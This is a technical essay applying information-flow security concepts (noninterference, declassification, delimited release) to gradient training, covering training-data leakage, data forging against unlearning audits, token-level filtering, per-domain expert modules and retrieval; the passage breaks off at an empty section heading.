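# Quantitative information flow and gradient training: bounding what training data can pass into a model

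## Noninterference, declassification and the training step

Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer security that measures how much a program's output reveals about its secret inputs. A more basic question is whether the output reveals anything at all. For most useful programs it does, so the amount is worth measuring.

Training a machine-learning model means running a program. Its inputs are examples (text, pictures, records of people), and its output is the model's weights, a long list of numbers that determine how the model responds. A hospital that trains on patient records may want to know how much of one record a stranger could recover from the weights. A developer that trains on web pages may want to know how much someone who wrote a single page could change the model's behaviour. Security researchers have spent more than four decades making such questions precise for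 ordinary programs.

The usual protection for secret data is access control, where the operating system checks who may open a file. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in their survey, *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, that this check doesn't control what a program does with the contents after reading them. Information-flow security instead follows the data through the computation. It divides a program's inputs into protected and public ones, and specifies an observer who sees the public inputs and some of the outputs. By convention, h ("high") stands for a protected variable and l ("low") for a public one.

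### Comparing two runs

Noninterference is the property that changing the protected inputs does not change what an observer sees. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it for a machine that several users share. A protected group of users does not interfere with the other users if, for every sequence of commands, removing the group's commands and running the machine again leaves the other users' output unchanged. For example, if the commands for creating, writing, modifying and deleting a file F do not interfere with a certain user, and F did not exist at the start, the machine will keep reporting to that user that F does not exist, no matter who has written to it.

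For programs, researchers usually substitute inputs rather than delete commands. Start the program twice with the same public inputs and different protected inputs, and compare the public results. The program satisfies noninterference if the results agree for every such pair of starts. This one does:

```
h := h + 1
l := 2 * l
```

Whatever h holds, l ends at twice its starting value. The program can compute with the secret as much as it likes, so long as nothing reaches l. A line such as `l := h` would fail in an obvious way. The next program fails less obviously:

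```
l := 0
if h = 1 then l := 1
```

The run with h = 0 ends with l = 0 and the run with h = 1 ends with l = 1, even though no line copies h into l. The secret leaks through the branch, which the literature calls an implicit flow. As Sabelfeld and Myers explain, a monitor that checks the running program for suspicious assignments can miss this leak. When h is 0, the assignment never executes, so the monitor detects nothing, but an observer who sees that l is 0 still learns that h was not 1.

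Now look at that run by itself, with h = 0 and l = 0. There is nothing wrong with it. A harmless program that always sets l to 0 produces exactly the same run, and the only thing that separates the harmless program from the leaky one is what each would have done with a different h. This is why no single run can show noninterference, or show its absence. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave the name "hyperproperty" to a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs. They contrast it with rules like "never write to the network after reading a file", which one bad run is enough to refute. To refute noninterference for a deterministic program takes a pair of runs. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes a common version of the property as a formula that ranges over two runs, π and π′, with public input l and output o:

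∀π ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → **G** (o_π ↔ o_π′)

For every two runs, if the public inputs match, then the outputs match at every moment (**G** means "always"). The formula also suggests that we can check a program by pairing it with a copy of itself in which every variable is renamed, and proving that if l = l′ at the start then l = l′ at the end, whatever the values of h and h′. One pair of runs that violates this condition is enough to show that the program fails, but testing can't prove that the program passes unless it covers every pair.

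Whether a program satisfies noninterference depends on what the observer can see. The class notes *Information-flow Security* give the example of a loop that does nothing and runs forever if the secret h is true. An observer who can read only the public variables learns nothing about h, but one who can also tell whether the program has hung learns its value. Running time and power consumption can also reveal secrets.

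For a program that uses random numbers, as training does, a test for leaks has to compare the probabilities of the outputs, not only which outputs are possible. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit h, with no fixed rule for choosing among them. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so a test that compares only possible outputs will pass the system. But if the system picks h 98 times in 100, its output almost always equals h.

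### Integrity

Everything so far concerns confidentiality, which limits what protected data reveals to an observer. Integrity limits the effect of untrusted data on trusted results. Sabelfeld and Myers, in their survey, credit Biba with first seeing that integrity mirrors confidentiality. Bastys, Piessens and Sabelfeld (2018), in *Prudent Design Principles for Information Flow Control*, describe confidentiality as tracking information from secret sources to public outputs, and integrity as tracking it from untrusted sources to trusted outputs.

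The two-run test also works when data is labelled trusted or untrusted. Two runs with the same trusted inputs but different untrusted inputs must produce the same trusted result. If h in the leaky program above is something that a stranger typed, and l is a setting that only an administrator should control, the program lets the stranger choose the setting.

Integrity and confidentiality are not fully symmetric. A program can corrupt its own data by adding up a column wrongly, with no outsider involved, so integrity in the widest sense includes correctness, which has no counterpart in confidentiality. For training data, the relevant part of integrity is limiting the influence of untrusted sources, and that part is symmetric with confidentiality.

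### Deliberate release

Noninterference is too strict for much ordinary software. A payroll system that publishes the average salary violates it, because the average depends on every secret salary. A password check also violates it, because even a failed login reveals that the password is not the guess. Allowing such programs requires declassification, a deliberate, limited release of information that a policy otherwise protects, and some assurance that the program releases nothing else.

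By the mid-2000s there were many competing definitions of such assurance. Sabelfeld and Sands sorted them in *Declassification* by the question each one addresses. Mantel and Reinhard (2007) trace the questions "what", "who" and "where" to earlier work.

The *what* dimension of declassification concerns which information the system releases. A policy might release only whether a secret number is odd or even, so any two secrets with the same parity must lead to the same output. The policy sorts the possible secrets into groups, and the observer may learn which group the secret is in but not which secret it is. Sabelfeld and Sands treat "how much" as an abstraction of "what", so quantitative information flow belongs in this dimension.

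It matters *who* controls the release, because an attacker who can influence the mechanism may get it to disclose information its designers meant to keep secret. One safeguard, robust declassification, requires that an attacker who can interfere with the system learn no more than one who only observes it.

A declassification policy can limit *where* information is released, either to marked lines of code or to a designated component through which all outgoing information must pass.

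Declassification policies can restrict *when* information is released. For example, a vendor might release a software key only after payment. Sabelfeld and Sands say this category arguably also includes definitions that tolerate a leak as long as the observer's chance of telling two secrets apart stays below a small constant.

The same four questions apply to integrity, where the counterpart of declassification is endorsement. Endorsement means deciding to trust previously untrusted data, for example after checking a digital signature.

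A policy that answers only one of these questions can still let a program leak a secret. Bastys and colleagues show this with JSFlow, a JavaScript interpreter that tracks secret and public labels. A correct login program declassifies the result of comparing the guess with the password. If the programmer moves the annotation to the password itself, the program releases the whole password. JSFlow accepts both versions because it enforces only where declassification happens.

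#### Escape hatches

Sabelfeld and Myers proposed the best-known answer to "what", delimited release, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*. The programmer marks expressions with the word *declassify*, and these expressions are the program's escape hatches. The definition again compares two runs. If any two starting states agree on the public variables and on the value of every escape hatch, the public results must agree too. With no escape hatches, this is the same as noninterference.

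If the escape hatch is the average of two salaries, h₁ and h₂, a payroll program that publishes this average passes, because any two starting states with the same average give the same output. A program that first overwrites h₂ with h₁ and then publishes the "average" fails, because its output is just h₁. It prints 2 when the salaries start as 2 and 3, and 3 when they start as 3 and 2, although the escape hatch has the value 2.5 in both starting states.

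A second attack in the same paper works by repetition. A shopping program may release whether an electronic wallet holds at least the price of an item. The attacker runs this comparison in a loop, halving the price each time and subtracting it from the wallet whenever the wallet holds enough. Each comparison reveals one binary digit of the balance, so n rounds reveal all n digits. Delimited release rejects this program as well, because the escape hatch covers only one comparison, using the variables' initial values, and the loop makes many.

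Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a policy that lets a shop reveal at most four digits of a credit card number with each purchase, which is useful for keeping logs. The policy does not specify who picks the digits. An attacker who can pick them can request a different four at each purchase and learn all sixteen digits of an ordinary card after four purchases, even though each release obeys the policy.

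Whether delimited release prevents this depends on what counts as the program. If each purchase is a separate program, with "the four digits starting at position i" as the escape hatch and i as a public input, each one passes because it reveals exactly what its escape hatch permits. If the four purchases form one program that keeps changing i, the definition rejects it for the same reason that it rejects the wallet loop. Limiting each release therefore doesn't limit the total unless someone keeps track of the releases. Bounding what a single training step reveals has the same problem, because training consists of a very large number of small steps.

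The definition is also limited because it does not account for how hard a computation is to reverse. If the escape hatch is an encrypted form of h, and each value of h has its own encrypted form, then two states agree on the escape hatch only when they agree on h, so a program that publishes h unencrypted satisfies the definition.

#### Four principles

Sabelfeld and Sands also propose four sanity checks for any definition of safe release.

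- Semantic consistency: swapping a piece of code that contains no declassification for another piece that does the same thing should not change the verdict.
- Conservativity: for a program with no declassification, the definition should reduce to noninterference.
- Monotonicity of release: adding a declassification to a secure program should never make it insecure, since more permission cannot create a violation.
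- Non-occlusion: a declassification should not hide some other leak.

Non-occlusion rules out some bad definitions that satisfy the other three principles. Under one such definition, made deliberately bad, a program is secure if, for any two runs, either both look alike to the observer or at least one executes a *declassify*. A single pointless *declassify* then excuses every other leak in the program. Delimited release also fails non-occlusion, though less severely. Suppose a program openly publishes the square of h, and a branch that can never run contains an annotation permitting that release. The definition collects its escape hatches from the whole program text, including dead branches, so the annotation licenses the open leak. Sabelfeld and Sands do not insist that every definition satisfy all four principles, but they regard a failure as a sign of a possible vulnerability. That seems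 right for delimited release, where the observer learns only what the annotation names, but a reader of the code would look for the release in the wrong place.

### One step of gradient descent

The program that matters for the rest of the subject is a short one. Gradient descent starts from some weights w and improves them in small steps. Each step takes a batch of B training examples, where an example is an input x paired with the answer y that the model ought to give. A loss function scores how wrong the model's answer to each example is, with zero for a perfect answer. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The step averages the gradients g₁, …, g_B of the examples in the batch and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction:

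w_new = w − η · (g₁ + … + g_B) / B

The number η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move.

A model with a single weight w illustrates the training step. It outputs w·x, its loss is the squared error (w·x − y)², and it starts at w = 1 with learning rate η = 0.1. The batch holds two examples. For x = 2 and y = 6, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the gradient is 2 · (−4) · 2 = −16. For x = 1 and y = 1, the output is correct and the gradient is 0. The average gradient is −8, so the new weight is 1 + 0.1 · 8 = 1.8. If the first example had y = 5 instead, the new weight would be 1.6. These two runs are a small example of the two-run comparison. A large model has billions of weights and takes many thousands of such steps, each on a different batch, but the arithmetic of each step is the same.

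Training usually involves chance as well, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples. The same dataset can therefore lead to many different final models, some more probable than others. Differential privacy is a condition on those probabilities. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a training run with random noise added, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one unit of data, which might be one example or everything that one person contributed. Then M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

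Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Changing one unit of data can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Because D and D′ are interchangeable, the inequality also limits how far the probability can fall. The factor is about 1.11 when ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 when ε = 1. If ε and δ are both zero, the two datasets produce every outcome with the same probability, which is noninterference for a randomized program.

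## Why ordinary training violates noninterference, and which weaker policies make sense

Ordinary training violates noninterference, and a model with a single weight is enough to show why. Let the model be one number w, let each training example be a number x, and let the loss be ½(w − x)². The gradient is w − x, so a step on one example gives

w ← w − η(w − x) = (1 − η)w + ηx

The step keeps a fraction 1 − η of the old weight and mixes in a fraction η of the example. Each later step multiplies everything already in the weight by 1 − η, so after k later steps the example's contribution to w is

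η(1 − η)^k · x

If two runs are identical except that one protected example differs by 1, then with η = 0.1 their weights differ by 0.1 immediately after that example, by about 0.035 ten steps later and by about 0.0005 fifty steps later. The difference keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so training violates noninterference, which requires the two runs to agree exactly.

Large models have no such simple formula, because each new gradient depends on the weights that earlier examples produced. The effect of an early change can therefore grow or fade as training continues. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) note in *The Measure of Deception* that even a minor change in the data can make training produce a qualitatively different model.

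### Labels on weights

Information-flow tools often attach a label to every value, and a computed value inherits the labels of its inputs. In the one-weight model, w gets the protected label at the first protected example and keeps it, since every later step reads the old w. In a neural network, the gradient for one weight usually depends on many other weights, so the label soon covers every weight that training updates.

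The label can also be a list of permitted readers. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, use such lists to describe a company that trains one model on everyone's documents. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Alice and Charlie may read another, only Alice may use a model trained on both. If the training data also includes a document that only Bob may read, nobody may use the model. Letting anyone use the model who isn't cleared for the whole dataset amounts to declassification.

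Systems that track labels while a language model runs face a similar difficulty. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the basic scheme gives a model's response the labels of every message and tool description in its input, which is safe but may be too strict. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem and suggests graded labels, which would record how much information an output carries about each source. *GIF* (2026) measures such a quantity by how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. In one of its examples, where an address in the input passes no information to the output, this method gives the address a score of zero, while an attention-based method scores it at 9%.

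That address is a false alarm that better measurement removes. In the one-weight model, the label is correct because x does influence w. But an example used once, fifty steps before the end, has an influence of 0.0005, while an example used at every step has an influence close to 1. Both get the same label, and a label that is "yes" for every example and every weight carries no information.

### What an observer can recover

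In deterministic training with exact real numbers, an influence of 0.0005 is enough for an observer who knows the starting weight, the learning rate and the other examples to recover x exactly. The observer subtracts the contributions of the starting weight and the other examples from the final weight, then divides the remainder by η(1 − η)^k. For η = 0.1 and k = 50, this means multiplying by about 1,940. The same method works for smaller influences, with a larger multiplier.

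Sometimes the observer doesn't need to know the other examples either. With η = 0.9 and a starting weight of w = 0, training on the digits 3, 1 and 4 in that order moves the weight to 2.7, then 1.17, then 3.717. Dividing 3.717 by 0.9 gives 4.13, whose digits are the training examples in reverse order, and a longer run gives a longer decimal. Nobody deliberately trains with these settings, but the example shows that one exact number can hold an entire dataset.

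Real computers round numbers, so a weight stored to seven digits retains information about only the last seven or so examples. With η = 0.1, it retains information about each example for longer. A common 32-bit format stores numbers between 0.5 and 1 spaced about 0.00000006 apart, so fifty training steps after the protected example, different values of x between 0 and 1 can still lead to roughly 8,600 different final weights. An observer who knows everything else can determine x to within about 0.0001.

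Rounding can also erase an example's influence. Suppose the program rounds w to two decimals after each step, with η = 0.1, and two runs have reached 0.03 and 0.04. If the next example is 0.085, both runs round to 0.04 and are identical from then on. If instead all the remaining examples are 0, each update gives 0.027 and 0.036, which round back to 0.03 and 0.04, so the runs stay 0.01 apart, whereas exact arithmetic would have shrunk the gap. One pair of runs that stays apart is enough to violate noninterference.

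### Which datasets may look different

A weaker policy must specify which influence it allows. It can do this by grouping datasets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, as the parity policy groups numbers. Sabelfeld and Sands write such a grouping as an equivalence relation. The policy is noninterference if all datasets belong to one group, and it forbids nothing if each dataset has its own group. Useful policies for training lie between these extremes. Two datasets might count as equivalent if they contain the same examples in a different order, or if they agree on every example that a particular user may read. Wutschitz and colleagues use the second condition to define noninterference for a machine-learning system.

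Another candidate treats two datasets as equivalent if they have the same size and the same average, m. The one-weight model satisfies this policy when every step uses the whole dataset as its batch. The average gradient is then w − m, and after T steps

w_T = (1 − η)^T · w₀ + (1 − (1 − η)^T) · m

The data affects the weight only through m, so the datasets {0, 2} and {1, 1} give the same weight however long training runs. Training on one example at a time, with the same model and loss, breaks the policy. Starting from w₀ = 0 with η = 0.1, training on 0 and then 2 gives a weight of 0.2, training on 2 and then 0 gives 0.18, and training on 1 twice gives 0.19.

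Delimited release expresses the same kind of policy by naming a statistic that may be released, called the escape hatch. The natural choice for training is the average gradient. At the starting weight w₀, this is w₀ − m, and since w₀ is public, releasing it is the same as releasing m. But if a batch has only one example, the average gradient is w − x, so a policy that permits releasing it also permits releasing x.

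The policy must also fix the weights at which the program computes the gradient. For the model that outputs w·x and has the loss (w·x − y)², the average gradient over a dataset is

2(w · average of x² − average of xy)

At one value of w, this reveals a single combination of the two averages. A second value of w reveals another combination, and the two combinations together determine both averages. In a deep network, the gradient at each new set of weights can be a new statistic, so permission to release "the average gradient" at every step may cover thousands of different facts about the data.

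### Repeated epochs

Training usually makes several passes, called epochs, over the dataset, and the program normally reshuffles the batches between epochs. This recreates the repeated-release attack that recovers a credit card number four digits at a time.

Suppose a model trains on four protected examples, a = 3, b = 5, c = 8 and d = 2, in batches of two, and an observer knows which examples are in each batch and sees the weight after each step. Subtracting (1 − η) times the old weight from the new one and dividing by η gives the batch average.

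| Epoch | Batch averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | a and b: 4; c and d: 5 |
| 2 | a and c: 5.5; b and d: 3.5 |
| 3 | a and d: 2.5; b and c: 6.5 |

After two epochs the observer still can't determine the examples, because raising a and d by 1 while lowering b and c by 1 leaves all four averages unchanged. After the third, the observer can compute a = 4 + 5.5 − 6.5 = 3 and then the other three values.

As with the card purchases, a policy that allows the batch average as its escape hatch and checks each step separately accepts every step. A policy for training therefore has to cover the whole run, including every intermediate copy of the weights that an observer might obtain. Publishing only the final weight withholds the six averages from an observer, but the digits example shows that a final weight can reveal a lot by itself.

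### Who, where and when

The averages are answers to the question of *what* a training run may release. The other three dimensions of declassification matter too.

How much leaks can depend on who controls the data and its order. Someone who can move a protected example from fifty steps before the end to the last step raises its influence nearly 200 times, from about 0.0005 to 0.1. Someone who supplied the rest of a batch can subtract those examples from the batch average and read off the one that remains. Order also matters for integrity. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work in which an attacker who changed only the order of the data could stall training, or give the model behaviour that the dataset did not contain. Limiting x helps protect integrity. If x must lie between 0 and 1, a stranger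 who picks it fifty steps before the end can move the final weight by at most about 0.0005. Certificates against poisoned data provide this kind of bound for larger models.

A policy can restrict *where* protected data has an effect, for example by freezing most of the weights and training only a few, or by using protected examples only in certain steps. Modular models go further by giving each source of data its own component. But these restrictions don't limit *what* information enters the model, and a single permitted weight can hold a whole dataset. For this reason, Askarov and Sabelfeld's *Localized Delimited Release* combines "what" with "where" for ordinary programs. A combined policy for training might permit one statistic, computed at one marked step. Wutschitz and colleagues propose differentially private training as a candidate for such a step.

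*When* becomes important once people can withdraw their data. Suppose a developer trains the one-weight model on 3, 5, 8 and 2 until it settles at the average, 4.5, and publishes it. The person who contributed 8 asks for deletion, so the developer retrains from scratch without it and publishes the new weight, 3.33…. Anyone who kept the old model can now recover the deleted example by computing 4 × 4.5 − 3 × 3.33… = 8. *Forget Unlearning* identifies a further problem. People may delete their data because of what a published model does, which makes the records in the database depend on one another. As a result, even training a fresh model without a record doesn't guarantee that record's privacy.

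### The policies against the four principles

With exact arithmetic, both "what" policies satisfy three of Sabelfeld and Sands' principles. They reduce to noninterference when they permit no release (conservativity), and permitting more release never turns an acceptable run into a violation (monotonicity of release). They depend only on what training computes, so rewriting the code without changing its results doesn't affect whether it satisfies them (semantic consistency).

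Rounding complicates semantic consistency. In common 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 comes to 0.6. The last digit of a released average can therefore reveal something about the order of the data. A strict equivalence-relation policy may accept a program that adds the data in one order and reject a program that adds it in another, even though the two are equivalent in exact arithmetic.

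The two policies differ on non-occlusion. An equivalence relation is defined outside the code, so nothing in the code can make it more permissive. Delimited release depends on what the code marks as releasable, so a forgotten debugging line that marks a whole batch would permit a leak of that batch anywhere else in the training script, even if the line never runs.

Policies about where and when data may be released have more trouble with monotonicity, because they may count a release even when it reveals nothing. Suppose a hospital allows the release of a model trained on records A or a model trained on records B, but not both. Its script releases the A model and also "releases" a B model that never took a training step and so contains nothing about B. This violates the policy, and deleting the empty release removes the violation. A policy that protects data only until the model is released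 has a different problem: it allows what Sabelfeld and Sands call a trailing attack. A line added at the end of the script could save the raw data to a public folder, because the policy would no longer apply.

This suggests starting with an equivalence relation over the whole run, then adding any restrictions on place and time.

### Why a weight file cannot prove that data was unused

When nobody can tell a group of datasets apart, confidentiality is better protected, but an auditor will find it harder to prove that a developer left something out.

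If the one-weight model starts at 0 with η = 0.1 and its weight is 0.2 after one step, the batch may have been {2}, {1, 3} or {0, 4}. A developer who trained on 2 can correctly say that training on 1 and 3 would have produced the same file.

Thudi and colleagues study this problem for machine unlearning, which tries to remove an example's effect from a trained model. One family of methods adjusts the weights until they resemble those of a model that never saw the example. If a dataset without the example could have produced the original weights, the developer can meet this standard without changing them, so meeting it is not evidence that the example's effect was removed.

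They then give the auditor a log of the weights and the batch at every step. The auditor recomputes steps to check the log, allowing a small error ε for rounding. Dataset D′ *forges* dataset D if, for every log that training on D could produce, the developer can swap in batches from D′, keep all the weights, and still pass the check. When ε = 0, two datasets that forge each other can produce exactly the same sequences of weights, and Thudi and colleagues prove that mutual forging is then an equivalence relation on datasets. The relation only concerns which sequences are possible, so one dataset might still make a given sequence far more probable than the other does.

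The existence proof relies on large batches. If single-example updates have variance σ², the average over b independent examples has variance σ²/b, and the chance that it lies ε or more from its mean is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, that bound is 0.1 for a batch of 1,000 and 0.01 for a batch of 10,000. Two large batches from the same source therefore give nearly the same update. The proof assumes that both datasets come from the same source and that the developer can choose the batch size, so it gives little protection to a developer who trained on one highly unusual document.

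Thudi and colleagues tested forging on a small image classifier trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They removed one example, drew random batches from the rest, and kept the batch whose update was closest to the original update. With batches of 1,000, the error was around 10⁻⁶. When they drew replacements from only 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

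An auditor who reruns training from an honest log should expect small errors, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these errors. On the same hardware with 32-bit numbers, the largest error across four models was about 10⁻⁶, and for the MNIST classifier it was about 10⁻⁸. When existing attacks had to replace an entire batch, their errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. With the coarser bfloat16 format and only one example in 100 to replace, the attacks' errors were sometimes as small as honest ones.

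The auditor's threshold is also hard to set. Suliman and colleagues got zero error by fixing the order of operations and rerunning on the same processor, but they got an error of about 10⁻⁶ on a different processor. An auditor who tolerates an error of at most 10⁻⁸ could reject an honest developer who used different hardware.

Researchers have also studied whether forgeries exist at all. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions that an auditor can check at a particular training step. If they hold, no other set of examples could have produced that update. The conditions held at every step sampled in the paper's experiments. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many batches of real-valued examples may share a gradient, but finding one made of valid pictures and labels is hard. Dixit and colleagues prove that, for linear regression and simple networks, the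 volume of the set of single examples that match a given gradient to within ε shrinks at least in proportion to ε.

In the one-weight model, the set of replacements can be both infinite and vanishingly small. A single replacement for x must lie within ε of it, an interval of width 2ε. The pair {1, 3} can be replaced by any pair that adds up to 4, and these pairs form an infinite line with no area. A random pair will almost never fall on that line, but a developer looking for a replacement can find one immediately. Dixit and colleagues expect forged examples in realistic models to look odd enough for statistical tests to catch. That is plausible for pictures drawn from a smooth distribution but less so for web text, where exact copies are common and one copy can replace another with no error.

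All these replies help an auditor who has the log. The basic objection still applies to an auditor who has only the weight file, because that auditor has no steps to recompute. The file can still be good evidence that a developer *did* use some data, for instance when the model recites a long passage, but evidence that the developer did not use it has to come from the training process.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a computation followed stated rules without revealing its inputs. It also adds defences against two known forging attacks. Thudi and colleagues also recommend verifiable computation, but caution that a developer could train on the forbidden example, use the log of that run to find substitute batches, and then produce a valid proof of training on the substitutes. Ruling this out requires control over where the data came from and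 what the developer learned from earlier runs.

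## Exact noninterference by leaving data out or keeping it apart

If a training program never reads a file, changing the file cannot change the weights. Leaving data out is therefore the simplest way to get exact noninterference. It protects the data even from an observer who holds the complete weight file, but no user benefits from the data. Other exact designs train on the data but confine its influence to a separate part of the system, and switch that part off for users who lack permission.

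### Filtering documents and words

Omitting a known file, such as one hospital's records, is straightforward. To keep a model ignorant of a whole subject, a developer first has to find the relevant text, usually by running a classifier on every document. Whether a document is dropped then depends on its contents, so someone who edits a banned document until it passes the classifier changes the weights. Filtering therefore guarantees only that two datasets lead to the same model if the same text remains after filtering.

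Classifiers also make mistakes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered whole documents to keep hazardous biology out of models with public weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier can catch 98% of hazardous documents, which leaves 2% in the training data. At that setting, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, and the filter discards over 8% of the training data.

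Filtering individual words discards less harmless text than filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web text and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small can't use dangerous knowledge well enough to test. A classifier marked each token (a word or piece of a word) as medical or not. At the largest size, the model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with little or no loss in other subjects.

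Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens, with different guarantees. With loss masking, the model reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. They are still context for predicting the words around them, so changing one changes the gradient. With removal, the method behind the factor of 7,000, a placeholder replaces each medical word, so the word's content has no influence. The placeholders still reveal how much medical text there was and where it stood.

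Both methods are limited by the accuracy of their labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped more labels at random, filtering became much less effective, and the first additional errors reduced its effectiveness the most. Setting the classifier to discard more text can compensate for these errors, but the models then get worse at everything.

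### Different answers for different readers

A filter withholds data from everyone, so it doesn't suit a company whose engineers are each allowed to read only some of its code. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) defines noninterference for this case. It divides the training data D into security domains d₁, …, d_m, such as one per code repository. Each user's access policy a lists the domains that user may read. The observer sees answers to queries but not the weights.

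Let M_D(a, x) be the probability distribution over answers to query x, from a model trained on D and serving a user with policy a. The model satisfies noninterference for a if, for every query x and all datasets D and D′,

d_j = d′_j for every j in a ⇒ M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

Changing a repository that the user cannot read must leave the probability of every answer the same.

The condition that Wutschitz and colleagues use, agreement on every document that a user may read, also covers groups of users, such as colleagues writing a report together. For a group U, let D_U be the documents that every member may read. A system f satisfies noninterference if, for every group, query x and set S of possible outputs,

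D_U = D′_U ⇒ Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

One way to satisfy the definition is to build a system whose answer depends on D only through D_U. If D_U = D′_U, then

f(x, D, U) = f(x, D_U, U) = f(x, D′_U, U) = f(x, D′, U)

Training a separate model for each access policy has this form, but 50 domains allow 2⁵⁰ policies, or about a million billion.

### One module for each domain

Tiwari and colleagues get by with one module per domain, which they call an expert. Their design has three parts.

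*Isolation.* The developer freezes the weights of a language model trained on public data. For each domain, the developer then adds a small set of new weights, called an expert, and trains it on that domain alone. Each expert therefore depends only on the public model and its own domain.

*Gating.* For each query, the system picks the most relevant experts, three by default. Mixture-of-experts models normally learn how to make this choice from all the training data. That would leak information even if the user may read every chosen domain, because the choice would depend partly on data the user can't access. The secure version compares a vector for the start of the user's text with a vector for each accessible domain. It also favours domains with more data, measuring each domain's size as a share of the accessible data only.

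The system averages the chosen experts' predictions, giving more weight to experts that have predicted the user's text better so far. If two experts gave that text probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The calculation does not involve inaccessible domains.

A shortcut can undermine the gating rule. Tiwari and colleagues offer a gate that saves time with very large numbers of domains by sorting all of them into clusters in advance. For each query, it computes the clusters' centres from accessible domains only and searches the nearest cluster. But the clusters themselves depend on inaccessible domains too. Suppose the domains are points on a line, and a user may read the ones at 0, 5 and 9. The program forms the two clusters with the smallest squared distances from their centres. If a hidden domain lies at 10, the clusters are {0, 5} and {9, 10}, and a query at 5.5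 uses the experts at 0 and 5. If the hidden domain lies at 6, the clusters are {0} and {5, 6, 9}, and the same query uses the experts at 5 and 9. The answer can therefore depend on a domain the user can't read.

The gate that compares domains one by one avoids this problem. It was also slightly more accurate in the tests, and the extra time it takes is negligible for tens of thousands of domains, so there is little reason to use clusters when the guarantee matters.

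The tests measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Tiwari and colleagues added experts to GPT-2 for 50 Reddit forums, treated each forum as a domain, and tried 500 random access policies. Compared with the public model, perplexity fell by 11.5% on average when a user could read one forum and by about 38% when the user could read all 50. It fell by 48% with an unprotected model trained on all the data. With the OPT model and 79 code repositories, full access reduced perplexity by 44% to 62%, depending on the programming language, while the unprotected model reduced it by roughly 75%. The headline gains of 38% to 62% therefore apply to users who may read all the data, so nothing needs to be withheld from them.

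The reported slowdown in answering was at most 1.9%, but only because three graphics processors ran the three experts at the same time, each using up to 13% more memory than the baseline. Merging the experts' weights into one model avoids running three, but the gain on Reddit then falls from 38% to 29%.

### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

A retrieval system can use private documents without putting them in the model's weights. The model is trained on public data, and when a user sends a query, the system searches the documents that the user may read and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. Ordinary access control on the document store then gives noninterference.

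Wutschitz and colleagues compared this design with three others: a public model alone, one model fine-tuned on everything with differential privacy, and a separate fine-tuned model for each group of readers. They used GPT-3 and two collections of scientific articles, and treated authors as users who may read their own papers. Each model had to predict the rest of an abstract from its opening. The table gives perplexities for the 50 abstracts in each collection that they tested with every approach, when the model was given the first quarter of the abstract.

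| Design | Noninterference? | When access changes | Journal articles | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | Yes | No change needed | 10.2 | 11.8 |
| Fine-tuned on everything, without privacy | No | Retrain | 9.97 | 13.5 |
| One model per group of readers | Yes | Retrain the affected models | 8.39 | 10.3 |
| Retrieval | Yes | Update the access list | 7.77 | 8.00 |

The second row uses ordinary fine-tuning as a stand-in for differentially private training, which the GPT-3 fine-tuning service did not offer. Wutschitz and colleagues treated its result as the best that a private version could achieve. That can't be right for preprints, because a private model that learned nothing from the data would have matched the public model's 11.8, which is better than the 13.5 from ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how well differentially private training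 would have worked. A separate problem with using differential privacy for shared documents is that its guarantee weakens to group privacy when several people's files contain the same information.

Retrieval's lead is also partly due to the test's design, which let both retrieval and the per-group models use the body of the article whose abstract they were predicting. When retrieval used only the authors' other articles, it still reduced perplexity on the full test sets from 10.5 to 9.5 for journal articles and from 12.1 to 10.4 for preprints. This restriction matches the situation of someone writing about something new.

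Tiwari and colleagues argue that retrieval doesn't replace training. Long inputs take a lot of computation, and they expect fine-tuning to work better for learning a house style or combining knowledge from many documents. Retrieval still seems the better default for answering questions from a company's files, because when a user loses access to a document, it stops affecting that user's answers from the next query, with no retraining.

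### Modules from separate owners

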